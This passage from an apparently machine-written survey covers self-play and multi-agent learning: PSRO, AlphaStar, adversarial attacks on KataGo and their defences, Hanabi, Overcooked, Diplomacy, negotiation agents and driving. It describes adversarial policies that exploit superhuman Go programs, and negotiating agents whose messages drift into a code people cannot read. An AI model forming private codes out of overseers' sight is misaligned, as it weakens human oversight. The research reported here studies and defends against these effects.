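This is good evidence about the sampled agents but weaker evidence about the full games. Noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, and the Go experiment used a 3×3 board. The theory covers symmetric two-player zero-sum games without chance. Finding the size of the widest layer would require searching the whole game tree, which would already solve the game. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore offer the result as an explanation of why populations help, and a designer cannot use it to work out how many agents to train.

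This picture suggests that the higher the level at which training starts, the less varied the opponents it has to supply. Search and imitation of human games are two ways to start at a higher level.

### Choosing opponents deliberately

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, a method from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), chooses the opponents by calculation. It starts with one policy and repeats four steps:

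1. Play all the policies in the pool against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Work out a mixture of the policies from that table, for example its equilibrium.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible against the mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock next adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No policy can do better than break even against that, so the process stops. If step 2 put all the weight on the latest policy, PSRO would become ordinary self-play and cycle.

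However, the mixture's guarantee covers only the strategies in the table. An agent outside the pool might beat every policy in it. Step 3 uses reinforcement learning to search for such an agent, but the search can fail. The table also grows with every policy added.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested PSRO on games derived from Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. These games contain many cycles. Training against an equilibrium mixture of past policies did much better than self-play, and so did weighting all past policies equally. A variant that encouraged agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses did better still.

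AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, replaced the table with a league of agents that had different jobs.

| Type of agent | Main opponents | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and past members of the league, especially those that beat it | Play well against everyone |
| Main exploiter | The current main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | Past members of the whole league | Find weaknesses that the league shares |

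The league kept frozen copies of the exploiters, so main agents continued to face an attack even after the exploiter that found it had switched to another. The designers also periodically reset exploiters to a policy learned from human games, which made them search for new attacks. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret exploiters as a way to cover the styles of play around the main agents' current skill level.

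Strong play may not need any of this. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a two-player war game on a grid, in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent trained only against the latest copy of itself. After seven days on four graphics processors, it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

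Straka and colleagues deployed an agent whose weights were a running average over roughly the last thousand updates. This agent was weaker than the latest network early in training, but later it was stronger at every checkpoint, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that the average keeps some skill against opponents that the latest copy no longer meets. But averaging weights is not the same as averaging strategies, so the guarantee of fictitious play does not carry over.

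### Rewarding randomness

Straka and colleagues also gave the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The effect of such a bonus on the cycle can be calculated for rock-paper-scissors. If each new copy maximises its average payoff against the latest copy plus α times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, then it plays each move with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/α), where the payoff is that move's average against the latest copy.

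With α = 2, a first copy that always plays rock produces a second that plays rock, paper and scissors 31%, 51% and 19% of the time. The third plays them 28%, 35% and 37% of the time, and the fourth 34%, 32% and 34%. The probabilities spiral in towards one third each, even though each copy responds only to its predecessor. If α is below about 0.58, the bonus is too weak to stop the cycling.

The even mixture is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but most games have an uneven equilibrium, so a permanent bonus for randomness pulls the policy away from it. Designers can shrink the bonus during training, or reward closeness to a reference policy and keep updating the reference. DeepNash, a Stratego program from 2022, used the second method. Physics Today's *ai researchers solve game theory behind stratego* describes three steps: change the game to penalise straying from the reference policy,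 solve the changed game, and use the solution as the next reference.

MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a long-held assumption that methods built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose reinforcement learning in games with hidden information. In a large comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, summarised by Straka and colleagues, a carefully tuned general-purpose method with a simple term of this kind matched or beat PSRO and its relatives. The comparison measured exploitability on standard benchmark games, so the result concerns safety as well as win rates. Those games are small enough for exploitability to be measured, but Go is too large.

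### Hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see everything, so every position has a best move that a player can make every time. When information is hidden, players need to randomise again. In one small card game, for example, each player puts in one chip. The first player looks at a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and may then bet two more chips. If the first player bets, the second either folds or matches the bet to see the card. The first player always bets with a winning card, so they only have to decide how often to bluff with a losing one.

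If the first player never bluffs, the second should fold to every bet. The first should then always bluff, the second should always call, and the first should stop bluffing, so the best responses repeat in a cycle of four steps. In equilibrium, the first player bluffs with half of the losing cards and the second calls half of the bets. A third of all bets are then bluffs, so calling loses one chip on average, the same as folding. Bluffing with a losing card also loses one chip on average, the same as giving up.

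This problem is much larger in Stratego, where each side has 40 hidden pieces and the game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNash beat earlier programs in nearly every match and ranked third among the professional players on Gravon, an online platform. Ataraxos, the program by Sokota and colleagues that beat Pim Niemeijer, is much stronger than DeepNash. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos needed about a thirty-fourth as many training games. According to the same report, its training made large changes to the strategy at first and smaller, more careful ones later, partly to avoid cycling.

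The match against Niemeijer was also an informal test of exploitability. Ataraxos used a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer knew this, so he could look for weaknesses over the 20 games. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the match, records that the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer won only one game, which makes an easily found exploit unlikely, but 20 games gave him little time to find a less obvious one.

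### An attack on superhuman Go programs

When Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and professionals and enthusiasts had been practising against it since 2019. The researchers knew of no one who had previously exploited the weaknesses they found.

They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. It used a search like AlphaZero's, except that it chose the opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It started from random weights and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions that searched more.

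The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit with a rule against passing too early, then repeated the attack.

The second adversary found a deeper weakness. It encouraged KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack is called cyclic because of the ring of stones and is unrelated to cyclic strategies. It worked even when KataGo searched heavily.

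| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, but the downward trend fits their other tests.

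These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly in a game as large as Go. If wins count +1, losses count −1 and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is 0. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo then puts its exploitability at no less than about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. When KataGo searches ten million positions, the lower bound falls to 0.44.

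The adversary beats KataGo, a superhuman program, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the expectation that cycles fade as skill increases. It contradicts the strict layered model, in which a stronger layer beats everything below it. It is consistent with the looser version, based on clusters, which claims only that the best mixture of strategies from a stronger cluster at least breaks even against a weaker cluster. But that version doesn't guarantee that a single program near the top will avoid losing to weaker ones, and self-play usually produces a single program.

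A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. People have since used the attack against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, so the weakness is not limited to one set of weights.

### Three defences

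KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training against the defended network, it used a slightly different version of the same attack and won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One defence alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training the defender against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that might fail on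 large rings.

| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
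| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%, which shows that some attacks fail against deeper search. But the final attacker, trained with 26% as much computation as the defender, still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions.

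One attacker of the December 2023 network found a different trick. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

### Why copies do not correct the error

The rules of Go allow a player to capture a ring of stones and win by doing so. The failure is therefore in which strategies training finds, and the AlphaZero loop helps explain how such a serious mistake could last through millions of games.

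Suppose both copies treat a surrounded ring as safe. The player with the ring does not defend it, and the opponent's search hardly looks at the capturing moves, because the network gives them low probabilities and poor values. Say that such a ring appears in one game in 1,000, and that the opponent finds the capture by chance in one in 1,000 of those games. The ring then survives 99.9% of the time, and a network that gives it a 99.9% chance of surviving is correct for games between copies. The prediction is wrong only against opponents who know how to capture the ring, and the training data contains no such opponents because both players share the same mistake.

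The problem also barely affects the training score. If an opponent type makes up a fraction ε of training games, losing every game to it instead of half lowers the average score by ε. In this example, the capture occurs in one game in a million, so the loss is tiny. Exploitability, however, depends entirely on the opponent that does best against the agent, no matter how rare that opponent is in training. Self-play therefore lowers exploitability only to the extent that its games include such opponents, which is the problem of coverage.

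Tseng and colleagues infer by elimination that self-play is a likely cause. Many programs share the weakness, and changing the network's design did not remove it, which leaves either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. They did not train a Go program with a league, PSRO or DeepNash's method and then attack it, although they suggest such methods as possible remedies, as do Wang and colleagues.

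Missing examples also only partly explain the problem. In the alternating defence, 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker, so captured rings came up often in its training. It learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time when it searched 256 positions per move, but then lost to rings with different stones inside them. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle once they understand the idea. The number of attacks training has to cover therefore depends on how widely the network generalises from each one, and these networks generalised narrowly.

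Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

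## Cooperation, mixed motives and conventions only copies share

In a two-player zero-sum game, it does not matter which equilibrium training finds, because every equilibrium strategy has the same guarantee against any opponent. Games in which players share some or all of the reward lack this guarantee. They can have several equilibria with different values, and players who follow different equilibria can do worse than they would under any single one, as in the three-action game described earlier.

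The other player's mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an agent plans as if a person will play perfectly. When the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, and 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

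Copies rarely meet these problems late in training because they share the same habits. Some of those habits are conventions, arbitrary choices that work only if both players make them. Researchers look for these conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

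Two copies that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers, perhaps the fourth, and score 1 every time. Another pair might settle on the seventh. The nine levers differ only in position, so if every run is equally likely to end on any of them, players from different runs match one time in nine.

| Training method | Lever chosen | Average with a copy | Average with a stranger trained the same way |
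|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One of the nine that pay 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Other-play | The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry, φ, is a way of relabelling the situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping the fourth lever with the seventh is a symmetry, but swapping the fourth with the 0.9 lever is not, because their payoffs differ. If J is the average score of two policies, self-play looks for the pair that maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises

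E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

the average over all the relabellings of the partner. Suppose the players choose the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise choose among the nine. After relabelling, the partner's choice among the nine is random, so the average score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is 0.11 when p is 0 and 0.9 when p is 1, and no value in between does better than 0.9.

The objective suits play between strangers because relabelling the game in the same way for both players does not change their score. Randomly relabelling it for one player therefore has the same effect as randomly relabelling it for each player separately, which matches the situation of two agents that broke ties separately. In training, each player gets a new random relabelling every episode, so the pair cannot learn a habit such as "choose the fourth lever".

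If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, strangers could not average more than 0.1. Lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 raises their best average to 0.9, because both players can recognise that lever as different and choose it. The environment therefore determines how well players can coordinate without having met.

### Hanabi with copies, strangers and people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points, using a limited supply of hints about the colours or numbers of each other's cards. Players can also agree that a hint means something beyond its literal content, so many private codes are possible.

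Swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, and Hu and colleagues used these swaps as the symmetries for other-play. They tested two self-play methods, each with and without other-play: SAD, an existing method, and a version of SAD with an extra training task, predicting whether each card is playable or safe to discard. For each of the four resulting methods, they trained 12 networks with various designs and random seeds, then paired those networks with one another.

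| Method | Average score with a copy | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

When agents play with copies of themselves, the methods score almost identically, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to prefer one method to another. In one failing pair of SAD agents, the first used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction helped more than other-play alone did, probably because it made the agents rely on the literal meaning of hints.

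Other-play also left some codes in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are swapped. Other-play also requires designers to know the symmetries in advance, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of policies, each of which learns to play well with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive cross-play scores by training all the levels at the same time.

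Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the former and 85% with the latter. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent was a fairly strong baseline, since it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. But even the other-play agent did much worse with people than with agents like itself, probably because people bring habits that the rules of Hanabi do not imply.

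### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test coordination in movement as well as in planning. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns 20 points for the team. In most of the five kitchens, the cooks could easily get in each other's way or choose clashing plans.

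The researchers compared three kinds of agent. One trained with copies of itself, another trained in a population of agents, and the third trained with a model that imitated people. The researchers had a small set of games between humans, about 16 per kitchen, and used half to build this model and the other half to build a separate simulated person for testing.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically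 significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do.

Those habits were often trivial, and harmless between copies. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected traffic to move in one direction for each part of the job, and it kept bumping into people who came the other way until the people gave up.

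Any sufficiently varied partner might have helped, even if it did not resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the agents from the population failed in similar ways, but they did not rule it out. The members of that population all had the same network design and reward, so they may not have differed much. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent whose training partners followed deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat 3.25, the average score people reached with an expert human partner.

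Varied training partners are of limited help, though, if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the kitchen and considered a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent that had trained with a range of self-play partners still added onions to the person's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all tried to maximise the score and had no preferences of their own.

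### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy comes close to a natural experiment because it has two-player and seven-player versions that use the same map and the same kinds of orders. Players control armies and fleets in Europe, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" form, they cannot talk. The first player to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins.

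Units in Diplomacy have equal strength, so attacks depend on support. In an example from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), France and Germany both try to enter Burgundy and neither succeeds. If a French army in Marseille supports the army coming from Paris, France wins by two to one. Another country can also support an attack, but the supporting order has to match the attacking order exactly. Two allies who cannot talk therefore have to guess the same plan, much like players choosing a lever.

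Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on both versions of Diplomacy without human games, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders, so DORA could not compare them all. One network proposed a short list of orders for each player, and another estimated how good the resulting positions were. DORA then approximated an equilibrium among the listed orders, played it, and trained both networks towards the result. To find orders the first network had missed, DORA made small changes to good ones, altering the orders of neighbouring units together.

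In the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand, and it had no trouble with their unfamiliar styles. It was still exploitable, since an agent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games.

In the seven-player version, Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play against six copies of another. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so an agent as good as the others should average 14.3%. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier agents based on human games.

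| Agents compared | One of the first among six of the second | One of the second among six of the first |
|---|---|---|
| DORA and DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and a second DORA run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA and an agent started from human play | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human play and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |

SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA, which suggests that DORA was not simply a weak player. DORA was strong among copies of itself and slightly below average among agents that played like people. The third row is the best evidence that conventions caused this difference, because the two runs used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly when all its opponents came from the other run.

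Diplomacy is zero-sum with seven players as well as with two, since any share of the score one player gains comes from the others. The guarantee fails with more than two players because two of them can gain together at a third's expense. It then matters whether those two expect the same alliance.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

The agent in the table that started from human play used the same kind of training as DORA, except that its networks first learned from human games and the network that proposed orders then stayed fixed during self-play. The agent could learn which human-like orders worked best, but it could not drift towards orders that people would not consider. This raised the score against six SearchBots from DORA's 11.0% to 36.3%.

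A more flexible approach is to charge the agent for departing from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, add such a penalty to the search. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected payoff, the best policy under the penalty is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ).

The larger λ is, the closer the agent stays to human play and the less the payoff influences it. Suppose people in the lever game choose the first lever, which pays 1, 40% of the time, perhaps because it is nearest. They choose the 0.9 lever 12% of the time and each of the other eight levers, which also pay 1, 6% of the time. If both copies start from those frequencies and λ is 0.1, a single update raises the probability of the first lever from 40% to 95%. The human data break the tie between the levers that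 pay 1, and the reward strengthens the resulting preference. With a human partner, the first lever then earns an average of 0.4, compared with 0.11 for the 0.9 lever that other-play would choose and 0.10 for a random pick from the nine levers that pay 1.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) added this penalty to self-play in the seven-player game. The method draws λ from a range of values, so the agent, Diplodocus, trains with partners whose play ranges from nearly human to nearly optimal. Diplodocus itself plays mostly to win. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. Three expert players who reviewed DORA's games for the same paper were much less impressed with that agent. One wrote that DORA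 "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", and another said that it picked fights without finding the support it needed to win them.

Cicero, a program that Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022, extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate. It wrote its messages with a language model trained on human games. A planning module, anchored to human play, predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and the resulting plan guided what the messages proposed. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

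These results are strong evidence that anchoring makes an agent compatible with people. They are weaker evidence of how much anchoring adds to each agent's strength, because Diplodocus and Cicero also had better search and Cicero could talk.

### When the words become a private code

Negotiating in English relies on a convention, since words work only if both sides understand them in the same way. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook studied negotiation with a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to them. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people, trained a network to imitate them and then improved it with reinforcement learning on the value of the deals it made.

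When both agents learned from their conversations with each other, their messages drifted away from human language. Messages didn't have to be in English, and the reward depended only on who got which items, so the agents lost nothing by saying "ball ball ball" to ask for three balls, as long as both understood it. Lewis and colleagues therefore let only one agent learn and kept its partner fixed as a model of human negotiators. An agent that drifted into a code would have confused its partner and lost the deal.

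The training set-up caused the drift away from English, and the agents didn't need to intend to hide anything. A code that is shorter or easier to learn than English can spread between copies as soon as using it brings slightly more reward. Keeping the partner fixed prevents this, but gives up the main advantage of self-play, a partner that improves with the learner.

### Why independent learners defect

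Players in the lever game want the same outcome, and their only difficulty is agreeing on how to reach it. In a social dilemma, each player has a reason to avoid the outcome that is better for everyone, even when they can see it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs used in *LOQA* (2024). The learner's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
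|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Learner defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the learner cooperates with probability x and the partner with probability y, the learner's average payoff is −2 − x + 2y. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. A learner that improves its own payoff while treating the partner's policy as fixed will therefore lower x. The partner likewise lowers y, and both end up with −2, when they would each get −1 if both cooperated.

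Playing against a copy does not help the learner cooperate, because each update in ordinary self-play holds the other seat's policy fixed. If the learner took into account that its copy will always behave as it does, then y would equal x, its payoff would be −2 + x, and it would learn to cooperate.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates receives −1 per round, while one who always defects receives 0 in the first round and −2 in each later round. Cooperation is better if the discount factor is above one half. But two learners that start out playing at random do not yet reciprocate, so defecting is the better reply early in training, and they can settle on it before either learns to reciprocate.

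*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method that changes what the learner takes to be fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' policy settings, an ordinary learner improves its value V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the next learning step it expects the partner to take. That step depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the learner treats it. LOLA can therefore favour a policy that teaches the partner to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts, LOLA agents learn a form of tit-for-tat.

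LOLA also needs a game with suitable rules. In a single round, the partner gains 1 by defecting whatever the learner does, so the learner can't influence the partner's next learning step. It can do so only if the game continues and the players can observe and remember past moves.

LOLA also assumes that the learner's partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped, and proposes an update that is consistent for both. *LOQA* predicts the partner's behaviour from estimates of how much each action is worth to the partner.

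The same problem appears in language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models initially inclined to cooperate became more opportunistic in social dilemmas after ordinary reinforcement learning. It then applied Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA, which encourages actions that help the other player when the earlier exchange has gone well for the learner and discourages them when it has gone badly. The resulting models reached higher joint payoffs and still resisted greedy partners. So self-interested copies can learn to cooperate, but the designer has to change the learning rule as well as provide a game that allows reciprocity.

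### Self-play driving without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that self-play can produce a network that drives well with strangers, even though driving's shared goals, private goals and arbitrary conventions seem likely to make it fail. Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians on each map, and a single network controlled all of them. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training without seeing any human driving. It then beat the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks, although those systems were specialists and it had not trained on any of them.

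In one benchmark, Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes recorded from real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined the collisions and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. However, the other cars in Waymax follow only the paths that people drove, and a simple formula controls their speed, so the benchmark tests the policy against human routes more than against human reactions. The best-known result, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from traffic in which every driver was a copy of the policy.

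Still, a policy with private habits like those of the Hanabi agents should have crashed far more often. The environment probably prevented this in several ways.

**The map and the reward supplied the main driving conventions.** Choosing a side of the road is a lever game with two equal levers, but Gigaflow's drivers did not have to solve it because the map gave every lane a direction and the reward favoured following it. The reward also favoured staying near the lane's centre, and it penalised leaving the road, reversing and crossing a line at a red light. Its nine terms together contain a good deal of human knowledge about traffic.

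In a later attempt to reproduce the system, the copies developed their own way of deciding who goes first, which hardly depended on the road markings. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, with no reward for giving way at the lines that mark side roads. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though the lines require the car on the side road to do so. When the researchers hid the lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

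**Randomisation made it risky to rely on other drivers.** Each driver in Gigaflow had its own mixture of reward weights, so some were cautious, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Drivers knew their own weights but not other drivers' weights or destinations. Up to 5% of drivers were occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The designers also varied the size and handling of the vehicles and switched off traffic lights in 20% of episodes. As in other-play, a habit survives only if it works with many versions of the partner.

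Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not remove these features one at a time, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The Tartu policy offers a hint. It was trained with randomised reward weights, but Sisask and colleagues do not describe adding blind or erratically braking drivers, and they say it probably relies too much on other vehicles to cooperate. On one benchmark, it scored 29 out of 100 for driving, compared with Gigaflow's 93. However, its network was about a tenth of the size and it had never seen the benchmark's maps, so the difference has several possible causes.

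**Drivers can see and correct a misunderstanding.** Gigaflow's agents observed the position and speed of nearby vehicles several times a second and could brake if they had misjudged what another driver would do. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint may find out only after playing the wrong card. This comparison is an inference from the rules of the two environments and has not been tested directly.

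In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test by removing most of the aids used in Gigaflow. Their reward was +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise, and they did not randomise the drivers. They then added a penalty, like the one used in Diplomacy, that anchored the policy to varying amounts of human driving data. In the main test, the policy controlled one car while all other road users replayed recorded human behaviour.

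| Human driving used | At-fault collisions among replayed people | Leaving the road among replayed people | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. The collisions were also milder, with 2.0% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the anchor. Much of the difference came from the plain self-play policy driving faster. It finished its trips in 38 steps on average, while the anchored policy took 64. A discounted reward favours arriving early, and copies that all hurry can learn to drive through gaps that a person would not expect anyone to use. However, the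 anchored cars left the road somewhat more often.

Even the plain policy avoided at-fault collisions in about 98% of scenes, though its reward had no terms for lanes or traffic lights. But the scenes began with every vehicle where a person had driven it and lasted only nine seconds, so a strange convention had little time to matter.

Researchers disagree about whether such anchors are worthwhile. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as a reference because policies that only maximise reward may be unpredictable to people. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier anchored method for tying behaviour to the recorded driving and keeping self-play from exploring beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) seeks realism through the environment instead. It notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists moved according to the same equations as its cars, and gives each type of road user its own motion,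 rewards and goals.

Cornelisse and colleagues' policies drove much better than the imitation models that anchored them, which suggests that a light anchor leaves plenty of room to improve. But the replayed people could not react, and on the 200 hardest scenes the anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

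## How rules, physics and available actions decide which skills pay

Gigaflow's drivers could only steer, accelerate and brake, so they learned only ways of driving. In other simulators, agents with arms and legs, or with objects to move, have learned skills that no designer wrote a reward for. Those skills still depend on details of the simulated world, including some that its designers had overlooked.

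### Wrestlers and kickers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues argued in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment it takes place in. They tested this in four one-against-one games, using a simulated four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a simulated humanoid with 17.

| Game | How to win | Behaviour that emerged |
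|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side first | Ants blocked opponents and toppled them with their legs |
| You Shall Not Pass | Cross the arena, or stop the other player from crossing | The blocker raised a hand, and the runner learned to duck |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Humanoids charged, butted with their heads and sidestepped at the edge |
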